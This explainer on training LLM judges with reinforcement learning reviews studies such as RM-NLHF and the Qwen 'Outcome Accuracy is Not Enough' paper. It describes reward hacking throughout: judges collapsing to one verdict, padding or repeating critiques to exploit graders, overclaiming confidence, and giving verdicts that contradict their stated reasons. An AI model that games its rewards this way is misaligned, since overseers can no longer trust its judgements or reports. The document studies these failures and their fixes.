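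When most answers are wrong, the collapse goes the other way. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a judge alongside the model whose solutions it checks, and the judge quickly began marking every solution "wrong". To counter this, the paper gives the rarer label more weight, in inverse proportion to the square root of each label's frequency. On a 4-to-1 split, the common label still has twice the total weight of the rare one, so the method reduces the imbalance without removing it.

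In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw the same drift towards "False" on data with more wrong solutions than right ones. They switched to balanced samples, and reinforcement learning then helped. When they used their 1.5-billion-parameter judge to weight the votes of 16 sampled solutions, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 55.5% before reinforcement learning to 58.2% after it. A plain majority vote got 55.7%. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) also trains its judge of scientific answers on equal numbers of right and wrong examples, so that the judge has to reason instead of relying on how common each label is.

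Other common safeguards do less to prevent constant verdicts. A format reward doesn't help, since a constant verdict can be correctly formatted. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is usually too small. Moving from an even split of verdicts to a constant one adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the measure of drift. With a weight of 0.04, that adds a penalty of about 0.03, while the reward rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8.

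Balancing the labels across the whole dataset isn't always enough either. *Heimdall* (2025), which trains a judge of mathematical solutions, warns about very easy or very hard problems, where the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. A judge trained on them may lean towards accepting answers to easy problems and rejecting answers to hard ones. Suppose half the training answers are right overall, but 80% are right on easy problems and 20% on hard ones. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 80% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, so reporting the two separately doesn't reveal that it judges by difficulty alone. Only a test with both right and wrong answers to the same problem would reveal this.

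### A check for collapse

A verdict reward can also stop a judge from giving nearly the same verdict every time. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and mark each of its own steps right or wrong. They first fine-tuned it on critiques by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning. One version received rewards only for its answers and format. The full version also received a reward of 1 when it correctly judged whether its final answer was right.

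| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on critiques | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for marks | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reward for marks | 89.8% | 42.6% |

After fine-tuning, the model accepted almost everything. The reward for marks made it stricter, at a modest cost in right answers that it rejected.

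Label accuracy would have shown little of this improvement. On MATH-500, one of the five test sets, the share of wrong answers that the model caught nearly doubled with the reward for marks, from 16.6% to 32.6%. Accuracy, calculated from the counts that Xu, Lan and colleagues publish, rose only from 87.7% to 88.5%. A model that marked every answer correct would have scored about 88%.

To check whether the model had collapsed into one verdict, they compared how often it marked an answer wrong with how often answers really were wrong. They report averages of 21% and 29%, and conclude that it had not collapsed. The check does rule out a constant verdict, but a judge that marked 21% of answers wrong at random would also pass. The gap also appears larger than reported, because their counts of right and wrong answers suggest that about 38% of answers were wrong on average. On Minerva, a set of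 quantitative science problems, the model accepted 82% of the answers even though 69% were wrong.

### Template outputs

In a deliberately extreme test, Yao, Wang and colleagues (*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) rewarded models for the form of their replies. These models are not judges, but answer questions about images and are meant to refuse the dangerous ones. The reward was 5 for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a further deduction for long replies. It did not depend on whether the question was dangerous. In the worst cases, the models gave the exact refusal sentence almost every time. An evaluating model classed about half of the outputs from GRPO-trained models as reward hacking, and about two thirds of those from models trained with another algorithm, RLOO.

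Another, less artificial reward depended only on whether the model refused and how risky the question was. With it, the smallest model's hacking rate on clear-cut questions was 42.6%. A reward that also included a comparison of the reply with a reference answer lowered the rate to 25.5%. Adding a bonus for mentioning objects in the image, checked by matching keywords, raised it to 27.7%.

A verdict reward does not favour a particular phrase in this sense, because "correct" earns nothing when the label is "wrong". The risk for judges comes from any rewards added to it. A developer who also rewarded rationales for mentioning "evidence" or "criteria" would be repeating the keyword experiment.

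### Claiming certainty

A judge can state its confidence along with its verdict. It is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when someone acts on the confidence, such as by sending doubtful cases to a person.

A 0-or-1 reward ignores stated confidence. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right, it earns 0.7 on average whether it claims to be 50% sure or certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. With c = 1 for a correct verdict, c = 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence q, the reward is

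R = c − (q − c)².

If a verdict has a true chance p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model reports its true chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence, when the true chance is 70% | Average 0-or-1 reward | Average reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
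| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The reward is still higher for the better verdict. Choosing the other answer, which has a 30% chance of being right, and reporting 30% confidence earns only 0.09 on average. This difference depends on the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, "A, 70% sure" and "B, 30% sure" both average −0.21, because both give A a 70% chance of being right. The reward would then not discourage the judge from choosing the answer it rates less likely to be right.

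Damani and colleagues also prove that some other confidence penalties are unsafe even with the correctness term. With the logarithmic score, a model answering an open question can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by guessing honestly. The wrong answer earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, averages −0.19. A pairwise judge is safer because it can be sure that one verdict is wrong only if it is certain that the other is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets, which Damani and colleagues had not shown.

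Their own experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions, so the results are indirect evidence about judges. The experiments measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0-or-1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
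| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, the model trained with the 0-or-1 reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These add up to 1, as they would if the model always claimed to be certain. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 0-or-1 reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. On other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error grew.

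Changing the reward mattered more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the model trained on 0-or-1 rewards that prompt lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

One possible reason confidence drifts upwards, even though the reward doesn't depend on it, is that a model's confident rollouts are right somewhat more often than its hesitant ones. A 0-or-1 reward would then reinforce confident wording along with the correct answers, just as it can reinforce mentions of clear headings.

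*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to judges. Its judge reads two answers and writes the probability that the second is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards that probability with a scoring rule whose expected reward is highest when the judge reports its true estimate, using a single human choice per pair as the label. The probability also serves as the verdict, so the judge can't name one answer while giving the other a higher probability. The goal is to match the share of people who prefer each answer. A well-trained judge might therefore report 70% because people disagree, even if it has quite high confidence in its estimate of the split.

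A judge's confidence can also be corrected after training. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 labelled answers to fit two numbers that rescale their judge's probabilities. While the policy model was learning, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when they took confidence from the same underlying model's next-word probabilities and applied the same correction. The judge was still overconfident on problems the policy model mostly failed, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor had predicted that the better-calibrated judge would also train a better policy model, but they list that prediction as only partly supported.

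### True or false against a score out of ten

A judge can also express degrees by giving a rating. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10, using the same judges and policy models as in their test of critiques. They trained the policy models but only prompted the judges. Ratings produced the better policy model in 10 of 16 comparisons.

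That lead is slim, since ratings would win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time even if the two formats were equally good. The result also depended on the judge. Ratings were ahead in seven of eight comparisons for GPT-OSS-20B and three of eight for the smaller Qwen model.

Ratings didn't make the judgements more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was lower with ratings in all four settings, and both judges' critiques usually supported the verdict less well. Ratings did produce fewer ties, so GRPO usually had fewer groups with identical rewards, which provide no learning signal.

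## How often correct verdicts come with faulty reasons: the RM-NLHF study

J1's developers measured how often its verdicts were right, but not how often its reasons were. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab measured both for a range of judges and found that many correct verdicts came with faulty reasons. They then trained a judge with extra reward for reasons that match a person's, a method they call RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback).

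### Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's

The study needed pairs of answers that people had compared and commented on, so it used Nvidia's HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare each pair and justify their choice in one or two sentences.

In the Alibaba tests, a judge ends its output with a short critique of the two answers and a verdict. A simple rule checks the verdict against the label. To grade the critique, a language model compares it with the human one and counts the key arguments in each, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer. The score is called F1:

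- precision = matches / the judge's key arguments
- recall = matches / the human's key arguments
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critique counts as flawed if its F1 is 0.5 or lower. When the human critique names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the grading model ignores the human's other points. In the earlier compound interest example, the fatal error is the wrong formula. A judge that names only that error scores 1, and one that only praises the other answer's headings scores 0. A judge that names the error and makes two other key arguments has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5, so its critique counts as flawed.

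| Judge | Verdicts that are correct | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Verdicts with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 44.24% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 61% |

RM-R1 is a judge trained with a verdict reward, and the other two are general models from 2025. The third column estimates spurious correctness as a share of each judge's own correct verdicts. The last column is calculated from the other two. Only Gemini's rate falls within the 20 to 30% range that Wang and colleagues give in their introduction. At these accuracies, coin-flip guessing alone would give rates of about 54%, 24% and 22%, so luck could explain much of the mismatch.

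### The comparison with mathematics

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution and assessed both the answer and the reasoning. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. The researchers attribute this to the large number of possible answers.

That explanation is plausible, but the two tests weren't equally strict. In mathematics the reasoning had to be valid, while in the preference test it had to agree with what a particular person wrote. A judge would fail the preference test if it gave a good reason that the person didn't mention.

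MATH-500 is also fairly easy, and unsound solutions are more common on harder problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step. For the model they tested on three sets of problems, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected 32 problems on which a small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 came from unsound reasoning. Gemini's rate of 30% is higher than its 26% on preferences, but the researchers chose problems where this was likely to happen.

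Guessing can't explain these cases, because the answers included whole numbers up to 999 and algebraic expressions. Mang and colleagues suspect that models partly remember answers from their training data, which a large range of possible answers doesn't prevent. They made the small model answer without any working and checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely. It was for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the answer without a derivation, compared with 63% of those where the solution was unsound in some other way.

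### A bonus for matching reasons

RM-NLHF keeps the verdict reward and adds a rationale reward:

- R = −1 if the output has the wrong format
- R = 0 if the verdict is wrong
- R = 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or lower
- R = 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In the compound interest example, the bonus changes the advantages of the eight rollouts as follows:

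| Rollouts | Verdict reward only | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, citing the formula | +0.77 | +1.22 | +1.44 |
| 3 right, citing the headings | +0.77 | +0.41 | +0.16 |
| 3 wrong | −1.29 | −1.22 | −1.12 |

Training still reinforces the rollouts that cite the headings, but much less than before. The bonus matters most when all eight verdicts are right, because the verdict reward alone then provides no training signal. If two of the eight cite the formula and earn the bonus, they get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training now discourages the superficial reason.

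Wang and colleagues give no bonus for a wrong verdict, because they found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. The scoring rule makes this likely, since a critique arguing for the wrong answer will rarely match one arguing for the right answer. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, the critiques' overlap with human critiques stagnated or fell late in training.

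### Choosing how to grade the critiques

Before settling on F1, the team labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several automatic graders on them. One grader, a meta-judge, was given the question, the answers and the critique, but no human critique. The others measured overlap with the human critique, using either all arguments or only the key ones. The table shows how many of the 49 critiques each grader classified correctly, with overlap measured by F1.

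| Grading model | Meta-judge | Overlap, all arguments | Overlap, key arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 36 |

The meta-judge had the harder task, since it had to work out for itself what was wrong with each answer. GPT-4o mini did far worse than a coin flip would. It may have approved nearly every critique, which would produce such a low score if most of them were flawed.

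For training, the team chose GPT-5 mini with key arguments, which cost much less than Gemini. It graded 42 of 49 critiques correctly (86%), which means it was wrong about one in seven. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

### Results against verdict-only training

The cleanest comparison is between two 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the same data with the same settings, one with the bonus and one without. The judge with the bonus gave more accurate verdicts on all seven benchmarks, with gains from 0.4 points on creative writing to 3.2 points on RewardBench 2. Its average was 63.4%, against 61.6% for the judge without it. The published average of 64.8% leaves out a benchmark on which the judge did poorly, which makes a gain of just under 2 points look like more than 3.

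The judge with the bonus also used a wider vocabulary in its critiques, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 for the judge without it. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often. These differences suggest that its critiques were more specific, but they don't show that the critiques were sound.

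An editing test gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on overlap with a human critique. RM-NLHF picked the two best answers to each question, RM-NLHF and the other judge each wrote a critique of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer, changing only what the critique called for. On 164 programming problems, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's, a difference of eight problems. On MATH-500 the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The answer RM-NLHF ranked first out of eight, unedited, was already correct on 86.0% of the programming problems, so its critiques added little to its choices.

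The team also trained policy models on the two judges' verdicts. Averaged over four model graders, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of head-to-head comparisons and lost 39%.

A rival group found much less benefit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, retrained RM-NLHF alongside a verdict-only judge and their own method, using 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. These are the average accuracies on seven benchmarks:

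| Starting model | Verdict reward only | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

The RM-NLHF bonus made almost no difference here. The policies that Li and colleagues trained on the Gemma judges also performed about equally, scoring 19.7 with RM-NLHF and 19.2 with verdicts alone on one chat benchmark. Li and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing best, and gave RM-NLHF about a fifth as much training as the Alibaba team did. Still, RM-NLHF's advantage may depend heavily on the model and the amount of training.

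EnGRICH also rewards good reasons, but checks them in more detail. An auxiliary model lists one to five specific points that a good critique of the two answers should cover, then checks whether the judge's critique covers, omits or misstates each one. The bonus rises gradually with the score instead of switching on at 0.5. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the judge gets one chance to revise a critique using the list.

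When Li and colleagues removed only the bonus from the Gemma version, the share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, and average accuracy fell by about 2 points. So a reward for reasons can improve both reasons and verdicts, even though RM-NLHF's simpler bonus barely changed the verdicts in their experiments.

### Predicting the bonus where no human critique exists

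Most preference data has labels but no written reasons. Of the 164,000 pairs in the Alibaba training set, only 36,000 came with human critiques. The simplest solution is to give the bonus on those pairs and use the plain verdict reward on the rest. In a smaller experiment, this did worse than using the plain reward everywhere. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the conflict between the two rewards.

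The RM-NLHF study instead trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, both answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques, where the true reward is known. On the other pairs, a correct verdict gets the predicted reward or 1, whichever is larger, and a wrong verdict still gets 0.

The judge's critiques change as it trains, so a predictor that learned only from early critiques becomes less accurate. At each training step, the team therefore updates MetaRM on the judge's latest critiques of pairs with human comments, then uses it to score the others. They tested this by withholding the human critiques from half of HelpSteer3:

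| Bonus on pairs without human critiques | Average accuracy, Qwen 7B | Average accuracy, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| From a fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| From a MetaRM updated during training | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Having a predictor helped more than updating it. Faster updates, with a higher learning rate and two passes over the data each time, lowered the Qwen judge's accuracy to 54.1%. Relying on MetaRM's prediction without checking the verdict worked slightly better than the standard method for Qwen (55.8%) but worse for Llama (61.4%). With grading and prediction included, each training step took 26% longer for the 7B judge and 17% longer for a 32B one.

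### New forms of reward hacking

A judge can also exploit a reward for its reasons. Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding recall, the share of the human's arguments that the judge also made. An extra criticism can raise recall but never lower it, so the judge learned to write far too many. Its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. F1 removes this incentive because it also depends on precision, which irrelevant arguments lower.

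With F1 and MetaRM in place, the judge began repeating the same critique late in long training runs. Its outputs became extremely long and its bonus kept rising, while its verdicts became less accurate. F1 is meant to count each argument only once, so the judge was probably exploiting mistakes by the grading model or MetaRM. The team instructed the grading model to check for repetition first and score any repetitive critique 0.

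Verdict accuracy can fall even though only correct verdicts earn the bonus. Suppose λ is 1 and a judge is right 70% of the time, earning the bonus on half of its correct verdicts. Its average reward is 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05. If it learns a trick that earns the bonus on 90% of its correct verdicts but lowers its accuracy to 65%, its average reward rises to 0.65 × 1.9 = 1.235.

### Whether overlap is a fair test of reasoning

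A one- or two-sentence human critique may leave out good reasons, and Nvidia's quality checks don't address this. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three annotations of each pair that agreed most about which answer was better and by how much. They report high agreement between annotators, but this is also agreement on the choices, not on the reasons for them.

People can agree on a label for different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another. On about 13% of the items, some of them chose the same label but gave very different explanations. Judging chat answers involves more considerations, so the figure may well be higher there.

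One of the Alibaba team's examples of a flawed critique shows how hard it can be to decide whether a judge's reasons match a human's. Two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution, and both the judge and the human prefer the first. The judge prefers it because it lists several connected causes. The human prefers it because the second answer inaccurately blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. These reasons are closely related, but they don't match because the judge praises the first answer while the human criticises the second. However, the judge did make a real mistake when it called both answers factually correct.

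The test can also pass a bad critique. If the human names one fatal error, and the judge lists that error plus a second error that doesn't exist, the judge has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is then 0.67, which is enough for the full bonus. A judge can also get the bonus by repeating an annotator's mistake.

RM-R1's higher rate (44%, against Gemini's 26%) probably reflects worse reasoning, since both were compared with the same human critiques. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how often two people's critiques of the same pair would fail the test. If that figure were close to 26%, Gemini's reasons would match a person's about as often as another person's would.

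## What verdict-only training does to written reasons: the Qwen study

The RM-NLHF figures show how often trained judges give poor reasons, but not whether a verdict reward made the reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested this by training judges that differed only in whether the reward depended on the verdict alone or on both the verdict and the reasons. Their verdicts improved about equally during training, but the judge rewarded only for its verdicts ended up giving reasons further from people's than it had before training.

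Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model hides its real aims during training and behaves well so that nobody changes them. The experiments don't test for hidden aims.

### Counting recovered reasons

The study's measure, rationale consistency, is the share of human annotators' reasons that also appear in the judge's list. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, which RM-NLHF also used. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on each pair of answers into separate reasons, drops vague remarks and merges duplicates. The test set has 1,000 pairs, each with three to seven reasons, averaging 4.4.

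The judge lists its five main reasons and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 to 1. A point scores 1 if the judge makes it with the same key evidence, and 0 if the judge omits it, contradicts it or mentions it only vaguely. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so one broad remark can't cover several. For each pair,

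rationale consistency = total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human points,

and the reported figure is the average over all pairs.

In one pair, both answers respond to a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. Answer A has four slogans with hashtags. Answer B has three under a heading that describes them as having fewer than 100 characters. People preferred B, and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose it.

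| Human reason | Recovered by o3-mini | Recovered by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |

o3-mini listed B's emoji and clear labels as strengths. It also gave B credit for addressing the length limit, because B's heading mentions the limit and A doesn't. The stronger o3 estimated the lengths and reported that at least two of A's slogans were too long. Three of the four exceed the limit, but only because of their hashtags. Both models earn full marks for the verdict, but o3-mini gives none of the four human reasons and o3 gives three.

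The last human reason in the table is a fault in B, the winning answer, so it isn't a reason to prefer B. Rationale consistency therefore measures how many of the faults people noticed also appear in the judge's list, which is slightly different from measuring whether the list justifies the verdict.

Across 19 models, verdict accuracy ranged only from about 76% to 82%, while rationale consistency ranged from about 20% to 40%. Rationale consistency for o3-mini was almost half that of o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model gave nearly identical scores when used as graders, so the scores are repeatable, but both graders could be making the same mistakes.

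### The same verdict reward with different reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight rollouts per pair and two passes through the HelpSteer3 training data. They gave every judge the same instructions, to list specific reasons in order of importance, whether or not those reasons were rewarded.

The verdict reward rose almost identically under both schemes. Rationale consistency did not:

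| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The creative-writing test has 207 pairs with comments from a different group of annotators. It is a harder test of the combined reward than HelpSteer3, because the reasons used in training also came from HelpSteer3. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't state which of the two starting models these figures come from.

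HelpSteer3 has about 4.4 human points per pair, so the fall there amounts to roughly one fewer recovered point for every six pairs. The drop is modest but probably real. If scores for single pairs typically vary by 25 points around the average, chance could easily shift the difference between two judges by about 1 point on HelpSteer3 and 2 or 3 points on creative writing. The drops of 4.0 and 7.1 points are well outside those ranges. The combined reward's gain of 1.4 points on creative writing is within the range for chance, so the evidence that it improved reasons there is weak. But it did avoid most or all of the damage that verdict-only training caused. These rough margins don't include variation between training runs.

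### From evidence to praise

The kind of reason the judge gave changed much more than the number of recovered points. Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons into three types. Evidence-based reasons point to something specific, such as where an error occurs. Some reasons name a fault without locating it ("the code has a logical error"), and others are generic, such as saying one answer is more detailed. Before training, 93.6% of reasons were evidence-based. After verdict-only training, 45.4% were evidence-based, 32.7% named a fault without locating it, and 21.8% were generic. After training with the combined reward, 98.7% were evidence-based.

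DeepSeek-R1 also labelled any specific flaws in each reason. A reason can have several flaws, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Flaw | Before training | Verdicts alone | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Concerns only format, length or tone | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Can't be checked against the answers | 2.3% | 21.2% | About 0.2% or less |
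| Calls one answer more correct without evidence | 1.1% | 12.1% | About 0.2% or less |
| Calls one answer more relevant without evidence | 1.1% | 10.2% | About 0.2% or less |

Two other flaws, conclusions that don't follow and reasons that contradict each other, stayed below 1% throughout. Verdict-only training therefore made the list vague and one-sided but not illogical. None of the labels covers false reasons, so the table doesn't show whether false claims became more common.

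Wang, Liu and colleagues take the one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. They attribute the overall change to the effort of careful checking, arguing that the judge switches to easier cues once checking stops improving the reward. But a verdict reward doesn't penalise effort, so something else must make the low-effort reasons spread. Two explanations are possible, though the study tests neither. GRPO's averaging over tokens favours short correct rollouts, which might be the cause. Listing praise for one answer might also give the judge fewer chances to move away from a correct first impression.

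### Multiplying the two rewards

The combined reward is the verdict reward multiplied by a score for the reasons:

R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × average precision.

Average precision is a standard measure for ranked lists, such as search results. It is higher when the judge recovers more human points or puts them nearer the top. Each reason that matches a human point contributes the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points.

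In the compound interest example, suppose people gave two reasons for rejecting answer B: it uses the wrong formula, and its final amount is too low.

| Judge's reasons, in order | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Formula, amount, headings | (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.00 |
| Formula, headings, amount | (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 |
| Headings, formula, amount | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |
| Headings only | 0 |

This is much stricter than adding a bonus to the verdict reward, as RM-NLHF does. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, if the two that cite the formula have equal average precision, each gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training now discourages a correct verdict based on headings as strongly as a wrong verdict.

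This strict reward gives 0 to a correct verdict if the reason supporting it is good but missing from the human list. If none of the eight rollouts recovers a point from that list, every reward is 0, and the judge can't learn even the verdict from that pair.

Adding a reason to the end of the list can also never lower average precision, and may raise it. The judge has no five-reason limit during training, so it could gain a little by listing more. Wang, Liu and colleagues apply the limit when they measure rationale consistency, so longer lists can't explain the improvement in that measure.

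The combined reward also produced more accurate verdicts on benchmarks that played no part in training:

| Benchmark | 14B, verdicts alone | 14B, both | 30B, verdicts alone | 30B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 72.3% | 75.7% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 92.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 70.0% | 79.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
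| JudgeBench, knowledge | 55.8% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.6% | 91.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the gains are 32 more correct verdicts for the 14B model and 22 more for the 30B model. These gains are larger than those from RM-NLHF's bonus. A policy model trained with the 30B judge also did better than one trained with that judge's verdict-only counterpart.

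The 30B results only partly fit the earlier prediction that a verdict reward works well where the verdict depends on the reasoning. As predicted, rewarding the reasons added 6.2 points in chat and nothing in mathematics, but it also added 19 points on JudgeBench's coding questions. The 14B model improved in mathematics too, which the prediction doesn't explain.

### Reasons that contradict the verdict

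Rewarding only the reasons caused a different failure. The judge learned to write reasons that matched people's, but in 7.8% of cases its verdict contradicted the reasons it gave. The reward did not depend on the verdict, so it did not require the two to agree.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried adding the rewards instead of multiplying them. A sum weighted 80% towards reasons and 20% towards the verdict produced the most accurate verdicts. With the 30B judge, it averaged 85.5% on the two benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for multiplication and 80.3% for the verdict reward alone. But the reasons contradicted the verdict in 16.5% of cases with the weighted sum, compared with 0.9% with multiplication.

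Adding the two rewards is risky because a wrong verdict can earn more than a correct one. A wrong verdict with an average precision of 0.5 earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, while a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns 0.20. A judge that is unsure which answer won can therefore get most of the reward by listing likely human complaints, whatever its verdict. Multiplying the rewards prevents this because a wrong verdict then always earns 0.

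Other teams have found similar conflicts. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a critic that checks the actions of software agents operating a computer. During GRPO training, the critic's reasoning often contradicted its judgement. The developers added a reward of 1 when the two agreed, which they checked using a rule that weighs positive against negative remarks, supplemented by a language model. This reward does not require sound reasoning, because a critic can earn it with false reasons that support its judgement.

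Experiments with models that answer questions about images give mixed results on whether rewarding only the answer makes written reasoning worse. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), this reward raised average accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the reasoning became less reliable as training went on. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), answers matched their reasons about 2 percentage points more often after answer-only GRPO, and about 9 points more often after fine-tuning on written reasons.

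### Human reasons as the yardstick

Like RM-NLHF's overlap test, rationale consistency treats the human reasons as correct and complete, which they often aren't. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) compared the words that annotators of different ages and ethnicities marked as their reasons. On common-sense questions, the groups marked relatively few of the same words, even when everyone had chosen the same answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would also give, so the best models' 40% is hard to interpret.

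The comparison between judges is more trustworthy, because they are all scored against the same lists. But the lists favour criticism, because GPT-5 is instructed to keep only points about problems when it splits up the comments. A judge that switches from criticising the loser to praising the winner will lose credit, even if it has identified the same things.

In one of the study's examples, two answers describe a game character's fighting moves, and people listed answer B's lack of a section on unique abilities as a flaw. Before training, the judge wrote that A had this section and B didn't, which counted as a match. After verdict-only training, it wrote that A had all the required sections, including this one, which didn't count. It also pointed out two real spelling mistakes in B that weren't on the human list. Its score for the pair fell from one point in three to zero, although it noticed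 almost as much as before.

The matching can also count two different complaints as the same. In an example about a programming tool, people objected that a suggested option switched off more than the user had asked. The judge trained with the combined reward got credit for this point, although its reason was about a missing warning.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object in general to scoring a rationale by comparing it with a reference, because a valid rationale can differ from the reference and one that resembles it can still make unsupported claims. Their alternative, which needs no human-written reasons, checks whether the answers support each claim, whether the rationale covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so high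 scores on two checks can't make up for a very low score on the third.

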